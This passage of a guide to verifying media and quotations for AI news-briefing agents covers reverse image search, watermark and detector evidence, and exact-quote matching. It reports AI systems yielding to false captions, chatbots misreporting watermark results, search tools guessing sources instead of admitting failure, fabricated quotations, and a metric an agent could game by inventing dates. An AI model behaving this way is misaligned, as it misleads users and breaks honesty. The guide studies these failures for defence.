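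Descriptions of an image are more useful when the web has no copy to match. CJR reports that Bellingcat found several ChatGPT models better than Google Lens at identifying where a photo was taken. In the Tow Center's test, most of the models could read out-of-focus signs in a picture of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them find the exact spot. So an agent should run the reverse image search first, then use details in the picture to form guesses it can test against maps and news reports.

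Agents don't always use an image search tool when they have one. *MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on questions about pictures. On the easier questions, o3 scored 64% when given image search results, but 54% when it could choose its own tools. The researchers examined ten of the questions that o3 got right only with the supplied results. In nine of them, o3 had run no image search when choosing its own tools, apparently because it treated its own reading of the picture as sufficient. Newer models may choose better than o3, which dates from April 2025, but a developer can remove the problem by making reverse image search a fixed first step.

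### When the search finds no earlier copy

On First Draft's provenance scale, a photo gets the second-best rating if no other copy turns up and someone has done basic checks of its shadows and reflections. For a video, finding no other copy is enough. This was more defensible in January 2020, when convincing synthetic pictures were rare. It is too generous now, because a newly generated picture has no earlier copies either.

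An empty result can also mean that the search engine missed a copy. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 222 misleading videos by altering or re-editing real ones, mostly from YouTube, so every video had an earlier source. They ran 16 frames from each video through Google Lens and checked up to ten results per frame, but found only 26% of the sources. A likely reason is that search engines index a video's preview picture more reliably than the frames inside it.

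Those figures give a rough idea of how little an empty search shows. Suppose an agent thinks a clip is equally likely to be new or recycled. If the clip is new, the search will find nothing. If it is recycled, the search will still find nothing about 74% of the time. The empty result multiplies the odds that the clip is new by

P(no match | new) / P(no match | recycled) ≈ 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35,

which raises the probability from 50% to about 57%. The real figure for a plain repost should be higher, since edited clips are harder to match, and search engines probably cover photos much better than video frames. But if the question is whether someone filmed the clip last night or generated it last night, the search will find nothing either way. The ratio is then 1, and the agent has learned nothing. GPT-5 overlooked this when it judged the Gaza photo.

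Text searches can work better than image searches for finding the source of a video. Yu and colleagues' best text-based search found 60% of the sources while looking at no more than six candidate videos per search. They warn against searching for a summary of the clip, because if the clip tells a false story, the search terms will describe that story. It is better to search for details that are probably real, such as a shop name or a distinctive building, and to leave out anything that looks synthetic.

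### Captions that change what a model sees

An agent usually receives a picture with a caption, and the caption can change what the model reports seeing. Lai and Huang call this contextual sycophancy in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026). They built 998 test cases, half with ordinary photos and half with AI-generated scenes that defy common sense. Each case included a question about the picture and a sentence of text that was true, false or irrelevant. The hardest cases paired an AI-generated scene with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see.

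On those cases, GPT-5.1 answered correctly only 7.9% of the time, even though the prompt told it to prioritize the picture. It adopted the false sentence in 92% of them. The researchers then split the task into two steps. GPT-5.1 first described the picture without seeing the sentence, and a second request compared the description with the sentence and gave the answer. Accuracy rose to 84.2%. When GPT-5.1 could also see the sentence in the first step, accuracy was 63.7%, so hiding the text accounted for about 20 points of the improvement.

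The other five models lost less accuracy. Hiding the text during the first step raised accuracy by about 4 to 8 points for four of them and lowered it by about 5 for Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-Instruct did best when it was given everything at once. The source of the false text also mattered. When GPT-4o rewrote the sentences for 100 of the odd pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68% without any special procedure. Lai and Huang describe their work as a stress test, and it doesn't show how often real captions mislead agents. But false text also lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on ordinary photos, from 64% to 39%.

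Most agents can easily take the precaution of describing an image before reading its caption. In the Eastmere case, the model would describe the photo before it was given the words "Eastmere hospital". If the description contains "a covered entrance, ankle-deep water, part of a blue sign", the agent can check those details against the caption. If the model gets the caption first, it may report a hospital because the caption mentions one. A developer should test this on the particular model, since some models use text to interpret difficult pictures.

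### Agents built for tracing

The image-checking agent EviScene follows much of this procedure. Before each action, it notes what the last result established, what is still open and what the next tool call should clarify. It can read text in the picture and compare the picture with others it finds. It can run up to 16 web searches but only two reverse image searches per investigation. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites so that the agent had to find its own evidence.

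They tested it on 1,527 pictures from EviLens, their collection of 10,174. The full collection has 3,114 "supported" pictures, whose situations the evidence confirms, and 7,060 "refuted" ones. Two experts reviewed each picture, and a third settled disagreements. The table gives the results in percent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns, and the last column counts only correct verdicts with sufficient grounds.

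| Model and set-up | Supported pictures accepted | Refuted pictures rejected | Balanced accuracy | Correct with sufficient grounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no tools | 79.1 | 52.4 | 65.7 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools | 51.2 | 93.5 | 72.3 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, tools and training | 80.1 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.5, tools | 83.8 | 72.4 | 78.1 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, tools | 84.4 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 42.9 |

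The small Qwen model, given tools but no training, rejected almost half of the pictures it should have accepted. One possible explanation is that it counted empty searches against a picture. Wang and colleagues then trained it on 4,872 screened investigations by a much larger Qwen model, and afterwards on corrections to selected decisions the small model had made. Nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the first stage. Training mostly stopped the model from rejecting good pictures, but the share of refuted pictures that it failed to reject rose from about 7% to 22%. Whether that is a good trade depends on which error harms the user more.

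Web search contributed more than image search. The share of correct verdicts with sufficient grounds fell by 16 points without web search and by 12 points without the image search tools.

Two features of the test limit what the scores show. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded the answers, but it was also one of the competitors and helped choose the corrections in the second training stage, which could have favoured the trained agent a little. EviScene must also call every picture real or fake, which is a larger problem for an agent writing a briefing. Under its instructions, incomplete evidence proves neither, but it cannot answer "unresolved", which is the right answer for the Eastmere photo so far.

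*MemeTrace* (Shao, Ma et al., 2026) describes an agent that traces memes. The agent searches a database of more than 21,000 known memes, then runs a reverse image search, then searches the web. After each step, a model judges whether the evidence is sufficient. On 100 memes, reviewers from the research team rated the correctness of the agent's reports at 4.84 out of 5, against 4.21 for GPT-4o without search. The paper also proposes automatic quality measures. I would not use some of them for news, because they treat more dates and numbers as a good sign and more words like "maybe" as a sign of low confidence, so an agent could score well by inventing a date.

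Video is harder to check than images. Yu and colleagues tested nine models with an agent that searches for footage related to a clip and compares the two. The best model, GPT-5.5, found every falsehood in only 43% of the videos. Three researchers with video-editing experience did so in 37% of a 54-video subset, so the model's low score partly reflects the difficulty of the task.

### When to stop

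First Draft warns that verification can become "a fruitless path of obsession" and that journalists need to learn when to give up. EviScene's instructions contain a usable rule for this, which is to finish when no available action is likely to change the final judgement. By the same rule, an agent writing a briefing should stop when no check within its time and budget would change what it writes about the item.

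In Yu and colleagues' tests, the agent often stopped as soon as it had found the source video, without checking that it had understood what the edit changed. An agent that finds an earlier version of the Eastmere photo should still compare the two, because someone may have added the water. But accuracy peaked at six rounds of search for both models tested with different search limits, and further rounds brought in irrelevant results that misdirected the analysis. Six is a reasonable starting limit, though it comes from one set of videos.

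When the agent can't trace the item any further, it should save the earliest copy it found, since posts can disappear quickly. It should also record which searches found nothing and which failed to run, because a search that didn't run provides no evidence. Then it should mark the item as unresolved and list the open questions, rather than report the most likely origin as the answer.

Some items aren't worth tracing. First Draft suggests leaving alone content that few people have shared, partly because reporting on it may spread it further. That concern is weaker for a private briefing with one reader. A better test for an agent is whether any of the user's decisions or beliefs will depend on the item. If the hospital had already announced that its entrance was flooded, the agent could leave the photo out without tracing it. If the user is deciding whether to drive there, the photo matters,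 and checking the hospital's own website or phone line is better than running another image search. The agent shouldn't dismiss an item as too minor to trace if the user has asked about it directly.

In the Eastmere case, the agent checks the hospital's website, finds no statement and stops. It marks the photo "unresolved" and adds this note: "The earliest copy I found was posted in a community group at 5:40 a.m. Two reverse image searches found no older copy. The place matches the hospital's east entrance. The date is plausible but not established, and the photographer is unknown."

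## What watermarks, content credentials and fake detectors can show

Image searches could not rule out that someone generated the Eastmere photo overnight, but testing the file itself may help. The agent can look for content credentials and watermarks, or run a statistical detector for traces that generation leaves in pixels or sound. A model that processes only the picture can't detect credentials or a hidden watermark, so the agent needs separate tools for these checks.

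### Content credentials

The C2PA standard takes its name from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that maintains it. It works like this:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator that supports the standard saves a file along with a list of statements about it, such as the device, the time, the edits and whether AI was involved.
2. The software computes a hash of the file's content, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the list.
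3. It signs the list with a private key. An attached certificate says whose key it is.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash, test the signature and look up whether the certificate comes from a trusted issuer.
5. If someone edits the file in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new signed list that refers back to the old one.

A valid credential shows that the content has not changed since it was signed. How strong it is as evidence beyond that depends on the signer. If a camera had signed the Eastmere photo at 4 a.m., that would be good evidence of the date, though the camera's clock could be wrong or someone could have photographed a fake on a screen. A credential from an AI generator is strong evidence that the picture is synthetic, since hardly anyone has a reason to forge one.

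If a file no longer matches the hash in its content credential, it was changed after signing, though a website may only have resized it. A missing credential means very little. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that metadata is "often stripped accidentally" and is trivial to remove on purpose. Many sites discard it on upload, and a screenshot has none of the original's metadata.

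Many agents shrink or convert a picture before giving it to the model, which can remove its content credentials. The agent should download the largest available copy and check it before doing anything else to it.

### Hidden watermarks

Google's SynthID puts its watermark in the pixels. Gowal and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a neural network that changes each picture after it is generated, too slightly for people to notice. A second network checks for the change without the unmarked original or the prompt. It also reads a short code in the watermark, which can identify, for example, the model that made the picture.

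Every watermark detector has to balance missed watermarks against false alarms. In Google's own tests, a version of its detector for partner companies found 99.72% of watermarks in harshly edited pictures, with the false alarm rate set at 0.1%. The next best method found 83.37% (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). These figures may not apply to Google's public detector.

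A screenshot copies the pixels, so it usually copies the watermark too. In July 2026 the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark had survived screenshots across several platforms. Heavy compression and editing can still weaken the signal. Attackers may also try to remove or forge a watermark, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. Forgery is a particular worry in news because someone could discredit a genuine photo by adding a watermark to it.

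Google opened its detector to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). According to Rijo, it reads watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Support for Apple is due to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). The detector has daily limits and its terms ban bulk checking by software, so a developer can't simply have a busy agent check media through the website.

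"Watermark detected" means that an AI tool using SynthID probably generated or edited the file, though parts of the picture may still be real. The watermark can also be evidence of which company's tools someone used. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) used a SynthID watermark to trace a fake picture of the British home secretary to OpenAI's tools.

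Google's detector can be wrong about real pictures. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that the detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they weren't. Google then updated the tool. The denials aren't proof, because a politician may not know that an assistant edited a picture with a phone's AI eraser. But Google would have had little reason to change a detector that was working properly, so at least some of the results were probably wrong or misleading.

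Five images are too few to estimate an error rate, and the detector's help text says false alarms are very rare. But Google says people make a million verification requests a day. If most of those files had no watermark and the false alarm rate were 0.1%, the tool would still wrongly flag about 1,000 files a day.

"Watermark not detected" is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 10% of the pictures an agent finds are fake and that 40% of the fakes come from generators that use SynthID. The 40% is made up, since nobody seems to know the real share. Even if the detector caught nearly all of those SynthID fakes, a clean result would only lower the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to about 6%. For the Eastmere photo, the agent should write "no SynthID watermark found", not "not AI-generated".

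### Asking a chatbot about the watermark

Many people ask a chatbot whether a picture is AI-generated instead of using a detector, and an agent may do the same by asking its own model. This works badly unless the chatbot runs a detector. In 2025 a picture appeared to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. Google's AI Mode told users it was authentic. The news agency AFP traced it to a web developer, who said he had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator, Nano Banana. The Star's *AI's blind spot*, which carries AFP's account, also describes a fake picture of a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Google's Gemini had generated it, yet both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot called it genuine.

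The NewsGuard test of Sora clips shows how much depends on having the right tool. Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 videos of false claims and asked about each one twice, once with "is this real" and once with "is this AI-generated". They counted refusals as failures. This table gives the failure rates with Sora's visible logo and after a free tool had removed it:

| Chatbot | Logo visible | Logo removed |
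| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

Most of the success with the logo therefore came from reading a label that anyone could remove. Gemini did much better on pictures from Nano Banana Pro, a newer version of Google's generator. It identified all five as AI-generated after the testers had removed the visible marks, presumably because it could check for SynthID, though five is a tiny sample. In January, OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT couldn't determine whether content was AI-generated. OpenAI has since adopted SynthID and launched its own detection website.

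A chatbot can also misreport a result that the detector got right. Schenk (2026) tested this for the fact-checking site Lead Stories in *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*. He opened four chats with Gemini, uploaded a real file and an AI-generated one to each, and asked about the watermark after each upload. In all four chats, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second. Google told him on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault.

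Gemini had been inconsistent before that. In January the White House posted a doctored picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. When reporters asked Gemini to check the picture, it first answered that Google's AI had probably generated or modified it. Gemini later called the picture "an authentic photograph", and then said SynthID showed that Google's AI had not made it. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) explains that the reporters had already published the first answer. Google could not reproduce that answer. We know the picture was fake because a cabinet secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour earlier, with Levy Armstrong looking composed.

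Another error is misjudging how much of a picture AI made. In *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, Novak (2026) describes generating a picture of Donald Trump, the Texas politician Ken Paxton and the McDonald's character Grimace on a golf course. Gemini's answer was that someone had added Grimace to a real photo of the two men. A SynthID watermark couldn't have justified that answer, because it doesn't show that the rest of a picture is real.

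This suggests that an agent should call the detector directly and save its raw output with the file name. The model can explain the result, but its explanation shouldn't be the only record. The developer also needs to know which watermarks the tool covers. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that Gemini recognises only content from Google's own tools, whereas the public detector covers four companies.

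### What the law requires

A missing watermark should become more informative as marking becomes compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide image, video, audio or text generators to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026, although EU negotiators had agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December. The Act doesn't prescribe C2PA or SynthID. It exempts tools that only help with standard editing, so a lightly retouched photo may legally have no mark. Organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial, though the duty is lighter for obvious satire and art.

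Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. California's AI Transparency Act, which legislators postponed to August 2026, covers generators with more than a million monthly users. Companies that make these generators must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and offer the public a free detection tool.

These laws will do less to prevent deliberate deception than careless sharing. Someone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer can often switch the marking off, and metadata labels are easily lost, so agents will still find fakes with no mark.

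### Statistical detectors

An agent can try a statistical detector on unmarked files. Developers train the detector on many examples of real and AI-generated media so that it can tell them apart. It looks for patterns such as unusual noise in an image, inconsistent movement between video frames, or odd frequencies in a voice. It produces a score, and the user or the company chooses the threshold above which an item counts as AI-generated.

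A detector's score reflects the examples its developers used, and the pictures an agent finds may be quite different, so a score of 97% usually doesn't mean a 97% chance that the item is fake. In March 2026, for example, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter rumours that he was dead. The detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and people shared the score as proof that he had been killed. Comparison with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter that blurred the background had apparently caused the high score.

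That case comes from Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a NewsGuard test of five detectors. The testers took 15 genuine pictures related to the Iran war from credible sources. They made two more versions of each with AI, one with better lighting and a blurred background and one with a changed meaning, such as a ship that now appeared to be sinking. This table shows how often each detector called the pictures AI-generated, counting scores of 50% or more:

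| Detector | Real | Lightly retouched | Meaning changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI or Not | 7% | 87% | 100% |
| ZeroGPT | 20% | 80% | 93% |
| ScamAI | 40% | 93% | 80% |
| Hive | 0% | 27% | 60% or 73% |
| Sightengine | 0% | 27% | 33% |

(NewsGuard gives both a count and a percentage for Hive's last result, and they don't match.)

The detectors that never flagged a real picture also missed the most serious fakes. Sightengine's founder said its basic model targets fully AI-generated or heavily edited pictures, and the company has more advanced models for lighter edits. NewsGuard used the free or cheapest version of each tool, so paid versions may do better. Fifteen pictures is also a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flagged 18% of real pictures would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 15 right.

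Results in the middle column are hard to reduce to a yes or no. The label "AI-generated" is partly right for a news photo retouched with an AI tool, but the photo still shows the ship that was there. ScamAI's co-founder said his company deliberately classifies such pictures as AI-manipulated. An agent that passes on this result without explaining it will lead its user to reject a picture that is accurate in all important respects.

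Copying a file can cause a detector to flag a real picture or miss a fake. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can all make real pictures look AI-generated. The Eastmere photo, taken at night in the rain and then compressed by a social network, has most of these features. Copying can also obscure the traces of AI generation in a fake, and a screenshot adds a round of processing that the detector may not have been trained on. Unlike a missing watermark, a low score is some evidence that a file is genuine, but it's weak evidence if the file has been uploaded several times.

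### Cloned voices

Voice detectors have the same problem with copying. WhatsApp and phone calls remove much of a recording's fine detail, and music or street noise covers more of it. Detectors that do well on clean studio recordings can fail on such clips.

The best-known test on recordings from real circulation is now rather old. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on suspected deepfakes that people had encountered on social media and submitted to a detection service during 2024, including 56.5 hours of audio. The audio detectors' AUC fell by 48% compared with earlier benchmarks. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording. Guessing would score 0.5, so a detector that had been close to perfect would have ended up close to guessing. Commercial detectors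 did better, as did open-source ones after training on some of the new material, but they still fell short of human forensic analysts.

Cloning and detection have both changed since 2024, so these results don't show how accurate today's detectors are. They are still a good reason to distrust a company's accuracy figure unless the test recordings resembled those the agent will find.

For the 20-second clip that supposedly shows the mayor of Eastmere, the agent could also look for a SynthID watermark in the sound. The public detector marks the segments of a recording that contain one, which would help if someone had inserted a false sentence into a real speech. But the list of four companies doesn't include ElevenLabs, a leading maker of voice-cloning software. A low score from a voice detector wouldn't show that the speaker is the mayor either, since an impersonator or a man with a similar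 voice is also human.

### How much to believe a flag

What a flag is worth depends on how common fakes are among the pictures being checked. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real pictures. If *p* is the share of fakes, the chance that a flagged picture is fake is

P(fake | flag) = 0.90*p* / (0.90*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

For a picture without a flag, it is

P(fake | no flag) = 0.10*p* / (0.10*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)).

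For 1,000 pictures, this gives:

| Share of fakes | Fakes flagged | Real pictures flagged | Chance a flagged picture is fake | Chance an unflagged picture is fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 225 | about 38 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 9.5% |

If 10% of the pictures are fake, one flag in three is a false alarm, even though the detector seems accurate. If half are fake, nearly all the flags are right, but almost one in ten unflagged pictures is fake. An agent that treated unflagged pictures as real would do fairly well on ordinary news photos and much worse on viral rumours.

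The middle row is there because AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026). That figure covers more than pictures, and fact-checkers choose claims that look doubtful, so the share among all the pictures an agent retrieves is probably lower. It is probably higher among dramatic pictures from anonymous accounts on the morning after a disaster. Nobody knows the share for Eastmere, so the agent shouldn't claim to know it.

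Real detectors can be much worse than the one in the example. With ZeroGPT's rates from the NewsGuard test (93% of seriously altered pictures caught, 20% of real ones flagged), a flagged picture would have only a 34% chance of being fake if one picture in ten were fake. With ScamAI's rates, the chance would be 18%. The samples are too small for these figures to be precise, but a flag can easily be wrong more often than right. Compression from copying also makes a clean result less useful. If it cut the example detector's catch rate from 90% to 50%, and half of the pictures were fake, a picture that passed would still have a 34% chance of being fake.

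Running more detectors helps less than one might expect. If two detectors like the one in the example made independent mistakes, flags from both would raise the chance that a picture is fake from 10% to 97%. The true figure is lower because the same blur or compression can mislead both. In the NewsGuard test, at least one of the five tools disagreed with the others on 35 of 45 pictures. If an agent ran five detectors, each with a false alarm rate of only 5%, and reported any flag, it could wrongly flag up to 23% of real pictures.

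### Using several signals together

Detectors are most useful to fact-checkers when combined with other kinds of evidence. In October 2026 a TikTok account posted a picture of Donald Trump walking with John F. Kennedy Jr., who died in 1999. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Showing Donald Trump Walking With JFK Jr. Is AI-Generated* (2026) describes how the site checked the picture in December. The fact-checker ran a high-quality screenshot through two detectors. Hive gave a 99.5% likelihood of AI-generated content and Sightengine gave 99%. The site also found the original photo, which *The New York Times* had published in June 2025. It shows Trump alone.

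The original photo is much stronger evidence than the detector scores. Hive gave the genuine Netanyahu video a score almost as high, so its 99.5% isn't conclusive, and Sightengine's agreement adds only a little. The original shows exactly what someone changed, and a reader can compare the two pictures without trusting any software. The scores do suggest that AI, rather than ordinary photo editing, put the second man there. They are also useful earlier, as a reason to look for an original.

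A watermark can also add to what a date shows. In May 2026 people shared a picture of a huge crowd, claiming it showed that month's "Unite the Kingdom" march in London. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* found that the picture had been online since at least February and contained a SynthID watermark. The date alone disproved both that claim and a rival one that the picture showed a Shakira concert in Brazil on 2 May. The watermark showed that AI had made or edited the picture, so an agent that knew both facts wouldn't waste time looking for the real event.

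The Eastmere photo gives the agent much less evidence to combine. Suppose it has no content credentials and no SynthID watermark, and one detector scores it at 62%. The missing credentials and watermark are very weak evidence, and a compressed photo of a dark, wet scene might get that score whether or not it is genuine. The agent therefore still can't tell whether the photo is real. It should save the score with the detector's name and version, but it should not tell the user that the photo is "62% likely to be AI". It could add one sentence to its note: "Checks for AI generation were inconclusive."

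## Checking quotations and recorded speech

Quotations are easier to check than photos in one respect, because software can compare a quotation word for word with a record of what the person said. Getting the record is the hard part. In the Eastmere example, three websites attribute the words "We were told the wall would hold" to the mayor, but none links to a speech, transcript or recording.

### Three faults that look alike

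A reader who finds a false quotation in a briefing can't tell whether the source misquoted the speaker, the agent altered a correct quotation, or the agent made the quotation up.

An example of the first fault is from 2026, when the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, Canada's Conservative leader, as calling politicians who switched parties "turncoats". According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the article appeared on 14 April and the paper didn't correct it until 1 May. The editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, explains that an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. During those 17 days, an agent could have passed on words he never said even if it copied the article exactly.

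The EBU and BBC found problems with two quotations in a Perplexity answer about a strike by Birmingham's bin collectors. The answer quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, on "drastic pay reductions", but the BBC article it cited had "savage pay cuts". It also quoted a council spokesperson, but the BBC's evaluators couldn't find that quotation anywhere.

Two comparisons tell the faults apart:

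| Fault | Agent's draft against the page it retrieved | Retrieved page against the original record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source misquotes | Same words | Different words |
| Agent alters | Similar words | Same words |
| Agent invents | No matching words | No such quotation on the page |

An agent that saves the pages it retrieves can always check its quotations against them, so it has little excuse for altering or inventing any. It can only catch a source's misquotation if the original record exists and the agent can access it.

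Some cases fall in between. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war", but he said "It's a very stupid thing to do". Radio-Canada's evaluator thought the error probably came from outlets that had reported him as denouncing a "stupid" trade war. If so, ChatGPT took the outlets' words "trade war" and included them in the quotation as if Trudeau had said them.

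### How often assistants get quotations wrong

In a test published in February 2025, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, and its journalists compared the answers with the articles cited. They found that eight quotations, none of them from ChatGPT, had been altered or weren't in the cited article.

The BBC reported this as 13% of quotations, but the 13% is eight errors divided by the 62 answers that contained BBC quotations. Since an answer can contain several quotations, the share of individual quotations that were wrong was probably lower. The sample is also small, so even if the eight errors came from eight different answers, the underlying rate of answers with errors could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 23%.

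The larger EBU and BBC study from mid-2025 found a 12% rate of significant quotation problems, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Comparing this rate with the BBC's earlier 13% can't show whether assistants improved, because the later study counted only errors that journalists rated as significant and covered many more languages.

Both scores are out of date because the companies have replaced the models. Newer tests measure related things. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a benchmark report from autumn 2026, found many accurate answers to 22 questions asked daily for ten weeks, but its five criteria do not include quotation accuracy.

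In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a page supports the sentence that cites it. They gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, downloaded the cited pages, and used an AI judge to check 761,495 citations against them. For 30.6% of citations, the sentence misrepresented the page or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9% for the worst model. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all.

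That is not an error rate for quotations or for news. The researchers could download only 58% of the pages, and they used a small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge, though it agreed well with human reviewers on samples. Still, the result is a strong reason not to treat a working link beneath a quotation as evidence that the words are on the page, so the agent has to open the page and check.

### Finding the earliest record

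The agent should start by searching for a distinctive phrase from the quotation, in quotation marks. A complete recording is the best source. An official transcript or a statement on the speaker's own page is nearly as good, although official transcripts may be tidied. Hansard, the record of the British parliament, for example, leaves out repetitions and corrects obvious mistakes. A report by a journalist who was in the room is the next best source. An article that took the words from another article is useful mainly for its link to that article.

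An ordinary search engine is the right tool for this. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test the Tow Center ran in February 2025 and published in March. The researchers gave each of eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's title, publisher, date and link. They used only excerpts for which a normal Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

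The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94% of the time. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 answers. Broken links probably account for some of the failures, since 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. Some publishers had also blocked the tools from reading their sites, but most of the tools guessed when they should have reported that they couldn't find the article.

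Those tools are out of date too. In March 2026, CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* claimed that the problem was not improving, but it cited recent incidents rather than a new measurement.

An agent that can't find the source of a quotation may wrongly call it fake. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied the equivalent mistake with academic references. Their test covers references that don't exist or have wrong details, such as a false author, but not real papers that fail to support a claim. On references from real manuscripts, GPT-5.2 missed 101 of the 467 fakes and flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 genuine references as fake, so nearly four out of five of the references it flagged were genuine. On a cleaner set with artificially made errors, it flagged no genuine references.

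The researchers found that general-purpose models did not reliably run the searches they were told to run. Their own system, which has separate steps for searching the web and scholarly databases, wrongly flagged 149 genuine references and missed 23 fakes. Quotations are harder to check than references because most speech leaves no record comparable to a published paper's catalogue entry. If a resident told a reporter something on a flooded street, the reporter's article may be the only record. An agent that finds no record of a quotation can safely report that, but it needs more evidence to call the quotation fabricated.

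### Matching the words

The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU and BBC study, sets the standard that a quotation must give the exact words, in the same order, and attribute them to the right person. Software can test the first two requirements by ignoring differences in spacing and in the shape of quotation marks, then checking whether the quotation appears as an unbroken string in the saved record.

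A test that accepts near matches would miss errors that matter. After the singer Liam Payne died, his family said they would remember his "kind, funny and brave soul". Perplexity changed "funny" to "loving", added "always" and swapped the positions of two other words. Of the 22 words in its version, 20 are also in the original, so a program that accepted a 90% overlap would have passed it, even though his grieving family would notice the changes.

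It is safer still for the model to choose the passage and for software to copy it from the saved page into the draft, so that the model never retypes a quotation. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained quotations that an AI tool had fabricated, according to the site's *Editor's Note* (2026). Futurism's *Drawing Lines* names the person misquoted as Scott Shambaugh, an engineer, who had pointed out that he never said the words. According to *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, the reporter explained that he had been using an AI tool to help "extract relevant verbatim source material". A language model asked to extract text can instead generate similar text that looks like an exact copy.

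The software should also confirm that there is a text to copy from. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), Press Gazette's running record of such cases, describes a May 2026 article in the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*. Someone had used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received that article and made up the results. An agent runs the same risk whenever a page fails to load or its text is behind a paywall.

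This check has to cover every quotation in the draft, including those that seem incidental. When Full Fact asked whether Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly answered that he hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Someone who checked only the answer about the ban would have missed the false quotation.

### Speaker, date, translation and cuts

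Exact words can still mislead if the agent gets something else about them wrong.

An agent should check that it attributes a quotation to the right speaker. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal with the US "balanced and fair", but his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it, and the cited page named her. A subtler mistake is to attribute words to a more authoritative source. The BBC found that Perplexity attributed the phrase "passive, slow and disjointed", about the early pandemic response in Wales, to the official Covid-19 inquiry's report, when a lawyer for bereaved families had said it at a hearing. The agent should also state any connection that affects how a reader takes the words. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of US vice-president JD Vance.

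**Date and occasion.** The *New York Times* placed Poilievre's supposed remark in a March speech, but the correction quoted a different speech, from April. Looking for a transcript of the named speech is often the quickest way to test a quotation. Real quotations can also be attributed to a false occasion. *Science* removed an article in September 2026 after learning that its author was impersonating another journalist, and Tobitt notes that two of its quotations had already appeared in other writers' stories. If a quotation is older than the interview it supposedly comes from, the agent should drop the claim that it came from that interview.

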